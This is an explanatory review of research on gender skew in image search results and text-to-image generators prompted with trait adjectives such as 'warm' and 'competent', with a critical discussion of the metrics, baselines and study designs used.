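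The mean absolute deviation for the three prompts in the table is 0.238, which correctly shows that none of them gave equal numbers of women and men. But the values for "person" (0.234) and "competent person" (0.266) are close, even though the first prompt gave a large majority of women and the second a large majority of men. A generator whose gender balance reversed with every adjective could therefore get the same score as one whose balance stayed the same.

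Keeping the plus and minus signs gives an average of (0.234 + 0.214 − 0.266) / 3 = 0.061, which looks nearly balanced because the male skew for "competent" cancels most of the female skew for the other prompts. Friedrich and colleagues found signed averages near zero for occupations and left them out of the paper as misleading. They also counted the occupations with a majority of women, which preserves the direction but not the size of the skew.

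To test whether a generator treats agency and communion differently, a tester can subtract one share from the other. For "warm" and "competent", the difference is 71.4% − 23.4%, or 48 points. This calculation doesn't use the default share, so an odd result for the bare prompt can't distort it. The tester still needs the default share to find out which word caused the difference, and here it was almost entirely "competent".

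### How large a score chance produces

A generator that chose gender by a fair coin flip would still have an expected mean absolute deviation of approximately 0.4 / √*n* for *n* pictures per prompt. A hundred pictures would rarely split exactly 50–50, and taking absolute values keeps deviations in opposite directions from cancelling out.

| Pictures per prompt | Expected absolute deviation of a fair generator |
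|---|---|
| 12 | 0.113 |
| 24 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.040 |
| 192 | 0.029 |

Fraser and colleagues generated 12 pictures per adjective. With so few, a mean absolute deviation of 0.11 from an even gender split would not be evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce about that much. Adding adjectives makes the average steadier, but only generating more pictures per prompt reduces the deviation expected by chance.

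Friedrich and colleagues compare their scores with a random baseline, which they describe as the result of coin flips for 100 pictures. They simulated it by drawing shares from a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an expected deviation of about 0.08. The correct standard deviation for 100 flips is 0.05, so their baseline is twice as high as it should be and would be right for 25 pictures. Scores far above the baseline are still evidence of bias, but a small bias can look like chance. Over 20 adjectives with 100 pictures each, a fair generator would almost always score between 0.027 and 0.053, so a model that scored 0.08 would be clearly biased even though it matched their baseline.

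The absolute size of a shift will also be above zero even when the adjective has no effect, because two samples from the same generator will differ a little. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they compared the colours that slow and fast versions of image generators give to objects. They estimated how far two random samples from the slow version would differ and subtracted that amount. In simulations, this removed most of the inflation, but the corrected score still gave false alarms too often to serve as a statistical test. For testing, they instead used half the data to find the direction of each difference and the other half to measure its size. Tests of trait prompts can usually avoid this complication because the stereotype predicts the direction of the shift. They can then use the signed shift, which averages zero if the adjective has no effect.

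### Why a claim about agency needs many adjectives

Generating more pictures of "a competent person" makes the result for "competent" more precise, but it can't show how a generator treats agency as a whole. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a few words or pictures in an experiment to draw conclusions about a whole category. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that the chosen items are only a sample of those the researchers could have used, and that measuring one item repeatedly doesn't enlarge that sample. Ignoring this is called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

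Suppose the true share of women varies among agentic adjectives with a standard deviation *s*. For *k* randomly chosen adjectives with *n* pictures each, the standard error of the average share is at most:

√(*s*² / *k* + 0.25 / (*k* × *n*))

If *s* is 15 percentage points, 2,000 pictures generated from a single adjective give a standard error of about 15 points. Dividing the same 2,000 pictures among 20 adjectives reduces it to about 3.5 points. Increasing *n*, the number of pictures per adjective, shrinks only the second term, which is already small when *n* is 100.

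The statistical test also has to account for variation between adjectives. Fraser and colleagues pooled all the pictures from the six words at each end of a dimension and compared the two groups, so one strongly skewed word could make the difference significant even if the other five had no effect. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, favours a statistical model that includes the variation between items. Yin and colleagues used a simpler method, calculating their margins of error by resampling whole objects instead of single pictures. The choice of object accounted for about 18% of the variation in their results and the wording of the prompt for about 3%, which suggests that testers should add more items before adding more templates.

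The bare prompt should have many more pictures than any single adjective, because an error in the default share moves the shift for every adjective in the same direction.

### Equal shares, the default share or human beliefs

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the observed proportion minus the proportion in an ideal reference distribution, and that ideal depends on the context. For trait prompts, the choice of reference can change the sign of the score. The outputs for "warm person" were 71.4% women, which is 21 points above an equal split but two points below the default share.

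Equal shares are the simplest reference, and they allow comparisons across models and languages without a bare prompt. Friedrich and colleagues chose them because a model with users worldwide has no obvious population to match, though they say that no single reference is correct. But using equal shares counts the model's general skew again with every adjective, so "warm" gets a deviation of 0.214 even though it had no detectable effect.

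The default share solves that problem by isolating what the adjective adds. But it takes the generator's existing skew as the zero point, so a model that drew 99% men for every prompt would show no shift. It also depends on how the default prompt is worded. Teo and colleagues labelled about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures from four near-synonymous prompts. Women made up 54.8% for "a person", 26.2% for "a human being", 22.6% for "one person" and 18.6% for "an individual". An adjective that gave 40% women would seem to favour men if the default were "a person", but women if it were "an individual".

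The most direct way to judge whether an output is stereotypical is to compare it with what people believe. *MineTheGap* (2025) says the ideal comparison would be with the distribution people expect, but that nobody knows this distribution. Surveys indicate only the direction in which an adjective should shift the share of women. They predict little change for "competent", but the share fell sharply. They also predict a rise for "warm", which did not appear even though the default share of 73.4% left room for one.

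Wei and colleagues compared the faces from a neutral prompt with the world population, and the faces from emotional prompts with the neutral ones. The first comparison shows whom a generator draws by default, and the second shows what an emotional word changes. For trait prompts, the shift from the neutral prompt is better evidence that a model associates an adjective with a gender, while the distance from equal shares of women and men is more relevant to whether users will see enough women. Readers can calculate both if testers publish the number of women and men for every prompt.

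## Audits of image search engines

Researchers used trait adjectives to audit search engines before they used them to test image generators. A search engine selects and ranks existing pictures, so the results for "intelligent person" depend on which pictures people have published near those words and on how the engine orders them. Otterbacher and colleagues audited Bing this way in 2017, using the words from the five-country study. Researchers later used the same words to test DALL-E 2.

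### Counting women and men on Bing

Otterbacher and colleagues requested up to 1,000 images for "person" and for each of the 68 trait queries in four English-language markets: the UK, the US, India and South Africa. Bing returned an average of 979 images per trait query. With four markets, that was far too many to label by hand, so the researchers used two programs:

1. Clarifai, a commercial image tagger, gave each image 20 tags. The researchers kept the images tagged "portrait", which were nearly always photographs.
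2. LIWC, a program that counts words by category, searched the tags for 124 female words, such as "girl" and "mom", and 116 male ones, such as "boy" and "dad".
3. A photo with only female words counted as showing women, and one with only male words as showing men. All other photos, including those of mixed groups, counted as "other".

Human raters also labelled the photos returned for "person", as a check on the programs. The programs were right about 89% of the photos they labelled as showing women and 95% of those they labelled as showing men, but they found only 60% of the photos of women and 67% of the photos of men. The resulting ratio of women to men was only about 4% too low, because the programs counted about 67 for every 100 photos of women (60/0.89) and about 71 for every 100 photos of men (67/0.95). The check covered a single query in the UK market, and the error could be larger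 for some traits.

### Which traits brought up women

In searches for "person", men's lead over women was largest among the top-ranked results, which users are most likely to see. Across all results, 42% of the photos were assigned to men, 18% to women and the rest to "other". The default share of women among photos assigned to one gender was therefore 30%.

The researchers then used k-means clustering to group the trait queries by their proportions of women, men and "other". They chose three clusters and named them feminine, masculine and gender-neutral. Forty-two traits fell into the same cluster in all four markets (the paper's text gives 41, but its table lists 42). The last column of the table below leaves out the "other" photos.

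| Cluster | Examples | Women | Men | Other | Women, without "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine (12 traits) | warm, emotional, sensitive, shy, self-confident, detached | 37% | 23% | 39% | 62% |
| Masculine (17 traits) | competent, intelligent, rational, ambitious, lazy, gullible | 19% | 38% | 43% | 33% |
| Gender-neutral (13 traits) | caring, helpful, friendly, supportive, competitive, able | 19% | 23% | 58% | 45% |

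Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that the results reinforce the stereotypes of warm women and competent men, but the word lists only partly support this. "Caring", "helpful" and "friendly" are central examples of communion, yet they are in the neutral cluster, while the feminine cluster includes "self-confident" and "detached". Survey respondents firmly link "assertive" to men, but it was not masculine in any of the four markets. "Competent" and "intelligent" were masculine in all four, though most people now link them to neither gender.

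The masculine traits averaged 33% women, close to the default of 30% for "person", so adding "competent" or "rational" to the query typically changed the gender balance little. The neutral traits averaged 45%, 15 percentage points above the default. Relative to that default, the audit found an association between women and many communal words, including some that the researchers classified as neutral, but hardly any association between men and the words in the masculine cluster. The shift toward women was not limited to communal words, since the neutral cluster also includes "competitive" and "able".

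The large "other" category makes the neutral cluster harder to interpret. Helping and caring involve at least two people, so these queries probably returned many mixed groups. But the category also contains people whose gender the programs failed to detect. Human raters found a mixed group, an unclear gender or nobody in 18% of the photos for "person", while the programs put about 40% in "other".

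### Four markets, but not four independent tests

The agreement between markets is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bing often returned the same pictures in different markets. For a typical trait query, the British and South African results shared about 800 of 1,000 images, so finding that a trait leaned toward men in both countries is little more evidence than finding it in one. The other pairs of markets shared between 288 and 460 images, and usually seven of their top ten.

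The remaining 26 traits varied between markets. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" leaned toward women in the US and India but toward men in the UK and South Africa. Otterbacher and colleagues treat such differences as a sign that traits are gendered differently in different places. They may be right, but a few pictures can also make a trait near the border between two clusters switch clusters, and the audit did not examine who had published the pictures or where.

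### The test for backlash

Otterbacher and colleagues also looked for backlash, meaning a less favourable portrayal of people who defy a stereotype. In the British results for 12 agentic and seven warm traits, they counted how many photos had at least one tag from LIWC's "power" category, which includes words such as "success" and "superior". They compared each figure with the figure for the same gender in the results for "person". The table averages their published figures.

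| Query | Men's photos with power tags | Women's photos with power tags |
|---|---|---|
| "person" | 64% | 35% |
| Agentic traits | 71% | 28% |
| Warm traits | 58% | 24% |

Agentic adjectives were associated with more power tags for men and fewer for women, a statistically significant difference. Warm adjectives were associated with fewer power tags for both genders, with no significant difference between them. The researchers therefore report backlash against competent women but not against warm men. They relate the result to a double bind that psychologists have described in the workplace, where a woman has to seem agentic to be taken seriously as a leader but risks being disliked if she does not also seem warm.

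The figures fit that explanation poorly. If women lost power tags because they defied the stereotype, agentic women should have lost more than warm women, who conform to it. Instead they lost less, falling seven percentage points below "person", compared with 11 for warm women. The data do support the claim that men's photos gained power tags with agentic adjectives and women's did not.

The comparison was also less likely to detect backlash against men. It included fewer warm traits than agentic ones, which made a significant result harder to reach. It left out traits linked to low status, such as "shy" and "insecure", even though the paper cites earlier research that found men face backlash mainly when they seem too modest.

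The tags also come from Clarifai, which has associations of its own. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, gave Clarifai and five other taggers 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Clarifai tagged one woman "cute", "pretty" and "friendly", and another "man", "woman", "child" and "athlete". The comparison with "person" removes the effect if Clarifai adds power tags more readily to men's photos in general, but not if it adds them for, say, a suit only when a man is wearing it. The same doubt applies to LIWC's "sexual" category, which matched 35% of the women's photos for "person" and 2% of the men's. That category includes the word "love", so a match need not mean a sexualised picture.

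### Who notices the skew

Skewed image results do less harm if viewers recognise the skew. In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) showed about 280 people in the UK, the US and India grids of nine pictures from Google and asked for keywords that described them. They later revealed that the pictures were search results and told participants the query. Participants then rated the results from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective), and the researchers counted 1 to 4 as "not objective".

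| Query | Mostly shows | Rated "not objective" |
|---|---|---|
| "warm person" | Women | 33% |
| "smart person" | Men | 25% |
| "anxious person" | Women | 21% |
| "aggressive person" | Men | 21% |
| "hot air balloon" | – | 10% |

Most participants accepted even the skewed results as objective. They also completed a questionnaire that separates hostile sexism, an antipathy toward women, from benevolent sexism, a favourable but restrictive view of them. Each additional point of benevolent sexism lowered the odds of calling the results "not objective" by about 54% for "smart person" and 40% for "warm person". Hostile sexism did not predict these judgments, even for "anxious person", where the researchers had thought it might. Benevolent sexists already expect women to be warm, so they have little reason to object when a search for "warm person" returns a page of women.

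Participants who correctly guessed the queries for "smart" and "warm" scored higher on both kinds of sexism, which also suggests that the pictures matched their expectations. However, the correlations were weak. Nobody asked the participants about gender either, so the experiment is better evidence about who objects to a gender skew than about who notices it. Someone could notice that everyone pictured for "smart" was a man and still call the results objective because every picture fitted the query.

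Pictures can also change what viewers believe. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures of people in unfamiliar occupations, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker). When 90% of the people pictured were men, participants named a woman as the more likely member of the occupation 31% of the time, compared with 58% when the pictures showed equal numbers of men and women. Participants who saw mostly men were also less likely to choose a woman for the job. Such an effect is easier to produce with unfamiliar occupations than with traits, because people have much firmer beliefs about who is warm or intelligent.

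### "Intelligent person" on four search engines

Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, compared image results for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. In March 2021, they ran the queries in English from 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and northern California, and collected at least the top 100 images. Amazon's Rekognition program labelled the faces, and an assistant checked the labels. The researchers analysed only pictures with one face.

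The researchers' model counted every picture twice, once for whether it showed a woman's face and once for whether it showed a man's, so each odds ratio they report is the square of the ordinary odds that a picture shows a woman. For "person" on Bing, they report 0.228. Its square root is 0.48, which means about two men for every woman, although the researchers describe Bing as four times as likely to show men as women. The table converts their ratios to shares.

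| Engine | Women, "person" | Women, "intelligent person" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% | −22 points |
| Bing | 32% | 28% | −5 points |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% | −22 points |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% | +7 points |

All four shifts are statistically significant in the published analysis, but it counted a picture again whenever it appeared in another location, browser or week. Across the whole study, only about 3,200 of the roughly 21,000 pictures counted were distinct. In a rough recalculation that counts each picture once, only Google's shift is clearly larger than chance. Ulloa and colleagues advise caution about Baidu, which returned few usable pictures for English queries.

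They cite the 2017 audit when they call the fall in women's share a "backlash effect", but Otterbacher and colleagues used the term for how the pictures portray women, not how many there are. The newer study's closest equivalent to that is its measure of face-ism, the tendency to show men's faces and women's bodies. Experiments have linked more prominent faces to higher ratings of intelligence. On Google, the face took up a smaller part of the visible body in women's pictures than in men's, and adding "intelligent" to the search widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other engines showed no consistent pattern. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women also appear younger than men across occupations, although the US workforce has no such systematic difference.

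Ulloa and colleagues suspect that Google's even gender split for "person" comes from a deliberate correction that doesn't extend to longer queries. Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar pattern for occupations. Google's results for "CEO" matched the actual share of women, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women. Neither group could inspect Google's system, so the cause is unconfirmed.

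The share of men in image search results also varies by country. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google for "person" in 52 countries, using each country's main language. The share of men ranged from about 90% in Hungary and Turkey to about 30% in Belgium. It tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality, and inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation. For the 30 countries also searched three months earlier, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.60, so a default share measured in one month may not hold in later months.

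### From retrieved pictures to generated ones

These audits measure which pictures an engine returns for a phrase and how prominently it ranks them, but not how much of the result is due to the engine and how much to the web. Otterbacher and colleagues say they have not shown Bing's algorithm to be biased, since the skew could come from the pictures or the text around them. Results can also reflect a specialized meaning of the phrase. "Competent person" is a legal term in British and American workplace safety rules, so some of Bing's pictures may have illustrated safety training rather than competence in general.

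The researchers also chose the queries. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) collected 54,070 image queries from 643 Americans and found that only about 3% asked for people without specifying who. Fashion was by far the most common topic, and the results showed no clear overall gender skew on Google or Bing. Trait queries may matter more to journalists and marketers, who often need a picture to illustrate an abstract quality. Nobody can now repeat the 2017 audit with the same tool, because Microsoft retired Bing's public search API in August 2025.

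An image generator may have learned from many of the same web pictures that a search engine returns, but it does not rank them, and it can combine associations from captions that never contain the adjective. It can also keep producing new pictures, while repeating a search mostly returns the same ones. A skew in search results is therefore a reason to test a generator, but it does not predict what the test will find.

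Judging by the cluster averages, "warm" changed the gender balance on Bing, while "competent" hardly did. In the three generators that Weinmann and colleagues tested, "competent" changed the balance and "warm" hardly did. This difference is not visible in the shares of women alone, because women were the majority for "warm" and men for "competent" both on Bing and in the generators.

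## Experiments with image generators

Adding a trait adjective to a prompt often changes the share of women in an image generator's pictures, but the pattern differs between systems. Words about ability and drive have most consistently produced more men. Words about warmth raised the share of women in some generators and left it nearly unchanged in others. Researchers ran the first of these tests in October 2022, and the latest used systems from early 2025.

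### The first tests

Fraser and colleagues compared DALL-E 2, Midjourney 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. With each system, they generated 408 pictures, 12 for each of the 32 words in the ABC model's opposed pairs and 24 for the bare prompt. They expected more men for high-agency words such as "powerful" than for low-agency words such as "powerless", and more women for high-communion words such as "friendly" than for low-communion words such as "unfriendly".

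| System | Bare prompt | Agency words | Communion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | More women | More men at the high end | More men at the low end |
| Stable Diffusion | More women | No significant difference | More men at the low end |
| DALL-E 2 | More men | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In Midjourney, "high-status", "dominating", "dishonest" and "unpleasant" produced more men, while "powerless", "friendly" and "likable" produced more women. The words about beliefs made no significant difference to gender in any system. Across nine gender comparisons, Fraser and colleagues found three significant results, all in the direction they expected. Chance alone would most often produce none. The evidence is still weak because the samples were small and the words were pooled, and they call their findings preliminary.

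Stable Diffusion generated more women for the bare prompt but more men for the trait words overall, regardless of dimension, so adding almost any adjective seems to have shifted its images toward men. A tester who tried only "confident" could have mistaken this general effect for a link between agency and men. Comparing words from opposite ends of a dimension avoids this mistake. That comparison showed no significant agency effect in Stable Diffusion, and "powerful" tended to produce images of women.

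Naik and Nushi collected 50 pictures from DALL-E 2 for each of 63 adjectives from the five-country list, which Otterbacher and colleagues had already used on Bing. Three online workers labelled the gender of the person in each picture, and the majority label was used. The prompt without an adjective produced 30% women. Fourteen adjectives produced only men, and five produced at least as many women as men.

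| Kind of word | Only men | At least as many women as men |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and drive | decisive, energetic, industrious, intelligent, rational, striving, strong-minded | – |
| Warmth | – | affectionate, harmonious, sensitive, supportive, warm |
| Morality | moral, reliable | – |
| Self-importance or rigidity | boastful, dogmatic, egoistic | – |
| Other | gullible, self-critical | – |

These shifts are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true share of women for "a moral person" were also 30%, the prompt would produce 50 men in a row less than once in 50 million attempts. An adjective with a true share of 30% would reach an even split in only about one sample in 400.

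Naik and Nushi conclude that DALL-E 2 links competence to men and warmth to women. The first two rows fit that conclusion well, and "boastful" and "egoistic" fit a link between low communion and men. But "moral" and "reliable" are communal words, so a simple agency-communion reading predicts more women for them, yet they produced no images of women. Dividing communion into its facets helps explain this, because all five words with at least as many women as men concern warmth. The surveys of people's beliefs leave it unclear whether people link morality to women, so the all-male result for "moral" may not contradict a stereotype.

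The link between "gullible" and men is harder to explain, because the word is unflattering and unrelated to ability or drive. On Bing, "gullible" also leaned toward men in all four markets, as did "intelligent" and "rational", while "warm" and "sensitive" leaned toward women. This agreement between Bing and DALL-E 2 suggests that the model may have learned some of these associations from similar web pictures, though it does not explain why those pictures are skewed.

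Both studies' results for DALL-E 2 can be right, even though Fraser and colleagues found no gender difference on either agency or communion. Their high-agency words included "wealthy" and "high-status", which concern social standing, but none of the seven ability and drive words in the table. Their high-communion words mixed "friendly" with "trustworthy" and "sincere". If DALL-E 2 drew women for warmth words and men for morality words, averaging the two would hide both effects. A sample of twelve pictures per word would also miss many moderate shifts.

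Luccioni and colleagues asked a different question by putting adjectives in front of occupations. A prompt such as "compassionate CEO" tests whether an adjective can weaken the link between an occupation and men, but the occupation may obscure the adjective's effect. Their *Diffusion Bias Explorer* lets visitors compare two such combinations side by side for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. The tool can help visitors notice a possible association, but the published study left the adjectives out.

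### "Competent" on three platforms

In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (2025), Tanja Messingschlager and Markus Appel also started with an occupation, using Midjourney pictures of scientists from 2023. According to a summary by Weinmann and colleagues, who include both researchers, prompts with competence-related adjectives produced men's faces more often than prompts with warmth-related ones. This difference alone does not show whether the competence words raised the share of men or the warmth words raised the share of women. It also might not hold for people in general, since "scientist" has its own gender association.

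Weinmann and colleagues therefore dropped the occupation and added two more platforms. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the results. They predicted that the pictures would show more men than women, that "warm" would raise the share of women, and that "competent" would make the majority of men larger. Across the three platforms combined, only the last prediction held, in that "competent" raised the share of men, but it did so by turning a majority of women into a majority of men.

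The combined figures hide large differences between the platforms. Each percentage in the table is the share of women among 64 pictures.

| Platform | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" | Shift for "competent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% | −20 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% | −88 points |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% | −42 points |

"Competent" lowered the share of women on all three platforms. The smallest drop, in DALL·E 3, has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to large. The 0% for Stable Diffusion XL is based on 64 pictures, so the true share could be as high as about 5%.

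Weinmann and colleagues report no overrepresentation of men in Midjourney, since its 42% share of women does not differ significantly from an even split. By that standard, Midjourney is the least biased of the three models. But when the prompt included "competent", its share of women fell twice as far as DALL·E 3's, and the odds of a man rose about sevenfold, compared with about 2.4-fold in DALL·E 3. Midjourney therefore seems to associate "competent" with men more strongly than DALL·E 3 does. Its result is still close to an even split because its default share of women is high. Users who want pictures of competent people will get a fairly balanced set from Midjourney, but researchers studying what models have learned about the word should be more concerned about Midjourney than DALL·E 3.

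The combined fall of 50 points averages three very different shifts, so it does not describe any one platform. With two other platforms in the sample, the figure could have been considerably different. It is also based on only one adjective, "competent", and the legal meaning of "competent person" in workplace safety could explain part of the male skew. Checking the images for hard hats and safety vests would be an easy way to test this.

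Weinmann and colleagues reached DALL·E 3 through Microsoft Bing, so their counts describe Microsoft's version of the service, including any changes Microsoft made to prompts. Stable Diffusion XL was no longer the newest model in its family by March 2025. For occupations, *Newer Is Not Fairer* found it slightly more skewed than both the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so Stable Diffusion XL's result for "competent" may be a poor guide to the rest of the family.

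Weinmann and colleagues generated another 768 pictures with the prompts "man" and "woman" to see how the platforms portray each gender. Men's faces filled about 13% of the picture and women's about 10%, though face size did not differ by gender in Stable Diffusion XL. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6, but this difference was not significant in Midjourney. Women also smiled more intensely on the two platforms that produced smiling people. Earlier research has linked smaller faces, more head tilt and stronger smiles to lower status or to less attention to a person's mind. A generator could draw equal numbers of competent women and men and still make the women look more deferential, which a count of perceived gender would miss.

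### Why "warm" made no visible difference

The result for "warm" is surprising because people link warmth to women more firmly than they link any other trait to either gender.

The default share of women may already have been so high that "warm" had little room to raise it. If the adjective doubled the odds of a woman on every platform, the share would rise from 88% to 93% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 84% to 92% in Midjourney. The margin of error for each comparison is about 12 points, so Weinmann and colleagues could easily have missed an association of this size on both platforms.

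This explanation works much less well for DALL·E 3, whose share started at 48% and fell to 45%. Doubling the odds would have raised it to 65%, and an association as strong as the one for "competent" would have raised it to about 69%. The margin of error is about 17 points, so a small or moderate rise is still possible, but an effect as large as that of "competent" is unlikely.

In Naik and Nushi's test of DALL-E 2, where the share of women had room to rise, "warm" raised it from 30% to at least half. This shows that "warm" can shift a generator's pictures toward women, but the comparison with DALL·E 3 is inconclusive because the models and prompts differ.

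The physical sense of "warm" is another possible explanation. Weinmann and colleagues mention that a prompt for a warm person might produce someone in a woolly hat, and Fraser and colleagues had replaced "warm" with "friendly" for a similar reason. Photographers also call reddish or golden light warm. In "color portrait photograph of a warm person", a model could easily apply the adjective to the colours. Pictures based on either of these senses would presumably have about the default share of women, which would dilute any association with the personality trait.

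The ambiguity of "warm" can't be the whole explanation, because the word was just as ambiguous in Naik and Nushi's prompts and in the Bing searches, and the results leaned toward women in both. Its effect probably depends on the system and the surrounding words. Weinmann and colleagues recommend repeating the test with "friendly" and "trustworthy". "Friendly" would be the better replacement, since "trustworthy" concerns morality and may have a different gender association.

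The remaining possibility, most plausible for DALL·E 3, is that these generators do not associate warmth with women. One reason might be that DALL·E 3's ordinary portraits already look warm. Everyone it drew for "man" and "woman" smiled, as did 97% of the people in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. If DALL·E 3's pictures for "person" were similar, the word "warm" would have changed them little. Midjourney drew smiles in fewer than 1% of its pictures, so this explanation does not apply to it.

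The high default share is enough to explain the results for Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney. For DALL·E 3, the physical sense of the word and a weak or absent association are both reasonable explanations, and 64 pictures of one adjective are not enough to tell which is right. Testing the opposite trait would help on all three platforms. In Fraser and colleagues' study, the older versions of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion did produce more images of men for low-communion words.

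### Twenty adjectives in nine languages

MAGBIG, a benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, is by far the largest of these tests. Its final version, published in 2025, covers five models that accept prompts in several languages: MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2. The researchers scored the models by mean absolute deviation, using 100 images per prompt.

The models behaved similarly on adjective prompts. In a separate chart for MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, the adjective scores are above the random baseline in every language. Because that baseline is about twice as high as it should be for 100 pictures, scores above it are strong evidence that the adjective prompts did not produce women and men equally often.

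The skew was weaker for adjectives than for the 150 occupations. This may be because a job title suggests a more specific kind of person than a word like "considerate" does, but grammar may also account for part of the difference. In Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, the direct occupation prompts use masculine nouns, such as "Doktor". The adjective prompts use a word for "person" that is feminine in all of these languages except Arabic. If masculine nouns push pictures toward men, the occupation scores in these languages include an effect that most of the adjective scores lack. Comparing adjectives with occupations in English, Korean or Chinese would be fairer.

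MAGBIG is less informative about stereotypes than its size suggests, because mean absolute deviation ignores direction. The adjective scores show that many prompts produced unequal numbers of women and men, but not whether the masculine-coded words produced mostly men. The researchers also do not report the share of women for "a photo of the face of a person", which they used only as a reference text when measuring how well pictures matched their prompts, so readers cannot calculate how far each adjective shifted that share.

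Only a few examples show which gender the images favor. Sample pictures for "emotional person" from two models mostly show women in each of five languages, which fits the stereotype. For "ambitious", AltDiffusion produced only women from the German prompt and only men from the Japanese one. Friedrich and colleagues present this contrast as a sign that gender bias in multilingual models is inconsistent and unpredictable.

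That may be true, but the example is weak evidence for it because it consists of only six pictures per language. Even if a model chose gender by a fair coin flip in all nine languages, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one of the 20 adjectives produced six women in one language and six men in another. AltDiffusion also does not officially support German, and Friedrich and colleagues found that models often produced nearly random pictures in unsupported languages, so the German result is a poor guide to what the model associates with ambition.

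The German prompt also has a feminine noun, and grammatical gender can influence pictures considerably. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Content* with 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the French "sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. About a third of the nouns described personal traits. The researchers compared pictures from prompts in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish with those from English translations, using DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro.

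| Grammatical gender of the noun | Gender counted | English prompts | Gendered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Men | 22% | 73% |
| Feminine | Women | 28% | 38% |

Masculine grammar had a much larger effect than feminine grammar. However, the prompts often marked gender in several words. The French template for a feminine noun also has feminine forms of "single", "engaged" and "represented". A MAGBIG prompt usually has fewer such markers, so the effect of "eine Person" is probably smaller than the effects in the table. Saeed and colleagues still give a good reason to doubt that a difference between German and Japanese pictures comes from different beliefs about ambition. Friedrich and colleagues found no clear relation between the strength of the skew and how much a language uses grammatical gender. The two results are compatible because grammar can push pictures toward men for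 one prompt and toward women for another without making the average skew larger.

### Adjectives that do not describe personality

Several studies from 2025 tested somewhat newer models with other kinds of descriptive words. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) generated pictures of hospital staff using six models with publicly available weights. All six depicted every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men. The study also varied the words describing the portrait. "Corporate" produced more men and "beautiful" more women. Such changes had a strong effect on FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but hardly any on Qwen-Image.

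A trait-prompt test could therefore record almost no shift for Qwen-Image, even though *Beyond the Prompt* describes its male dominance across occupations as rigid.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 with prompts such as "a photo of a religious person" and with words for political ideologies. Most pictures showed men for every ideology except "democratic" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Since opposing ideologies both produced mostly men, the result looks more like a general male skew than an association with particular beliefs. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues, who found no gender difference between the two ends of the beliefs dimension.

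Another method is to start with a gender and search for words that produce it. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a program to find prompts that produce a strong gender skew without naming a gender. Some of the prompts that led to female doctors mentioned "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile", while prompts for male engineers described a serious expression and deep concentration. "Warm" cannot refer to temperature in "warm smile", so these prompts avoid the ambiguity of "warm person". However, the examples are a small, hand-picked sample, and each contains many other words that could have influenced the gender. They are most useful for suggesting words to test individually.

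### Systems the tests do not cover

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested trait prompts on the latest image generators. The newest commercial systems in existing trait-prompt tests are those Weinmann and colleagues used in spring 2025, which newer products have since replaced. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney 8. Their prompts specified the person's sex, so the images can't show which gender the generators would depict if given only an adjective.

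Alvero and colleagues' results show how much portraits can change between versions. Two programs that estimate attractiveness, and a third used as a check, found that the attractiveness gap between generated faces and photographs of real people shrank by more than half from Midjourney 6 to Midjourney 8, but human raters saw it grow. Alvero and colleagues could not tell which change in the models caused the programs' scores to fall. Gender associations could also grow, shrink or disappear between versions, so the 42% share of women in Midjourney 6.1's portraits of a "competent person" can't be used as an estimate for Midjourney 8.

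Gender associations do not necessarily fade as models improve. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found no steady decline in gender skew. Even for occupations historically held mostly by women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. A preliminary comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations.

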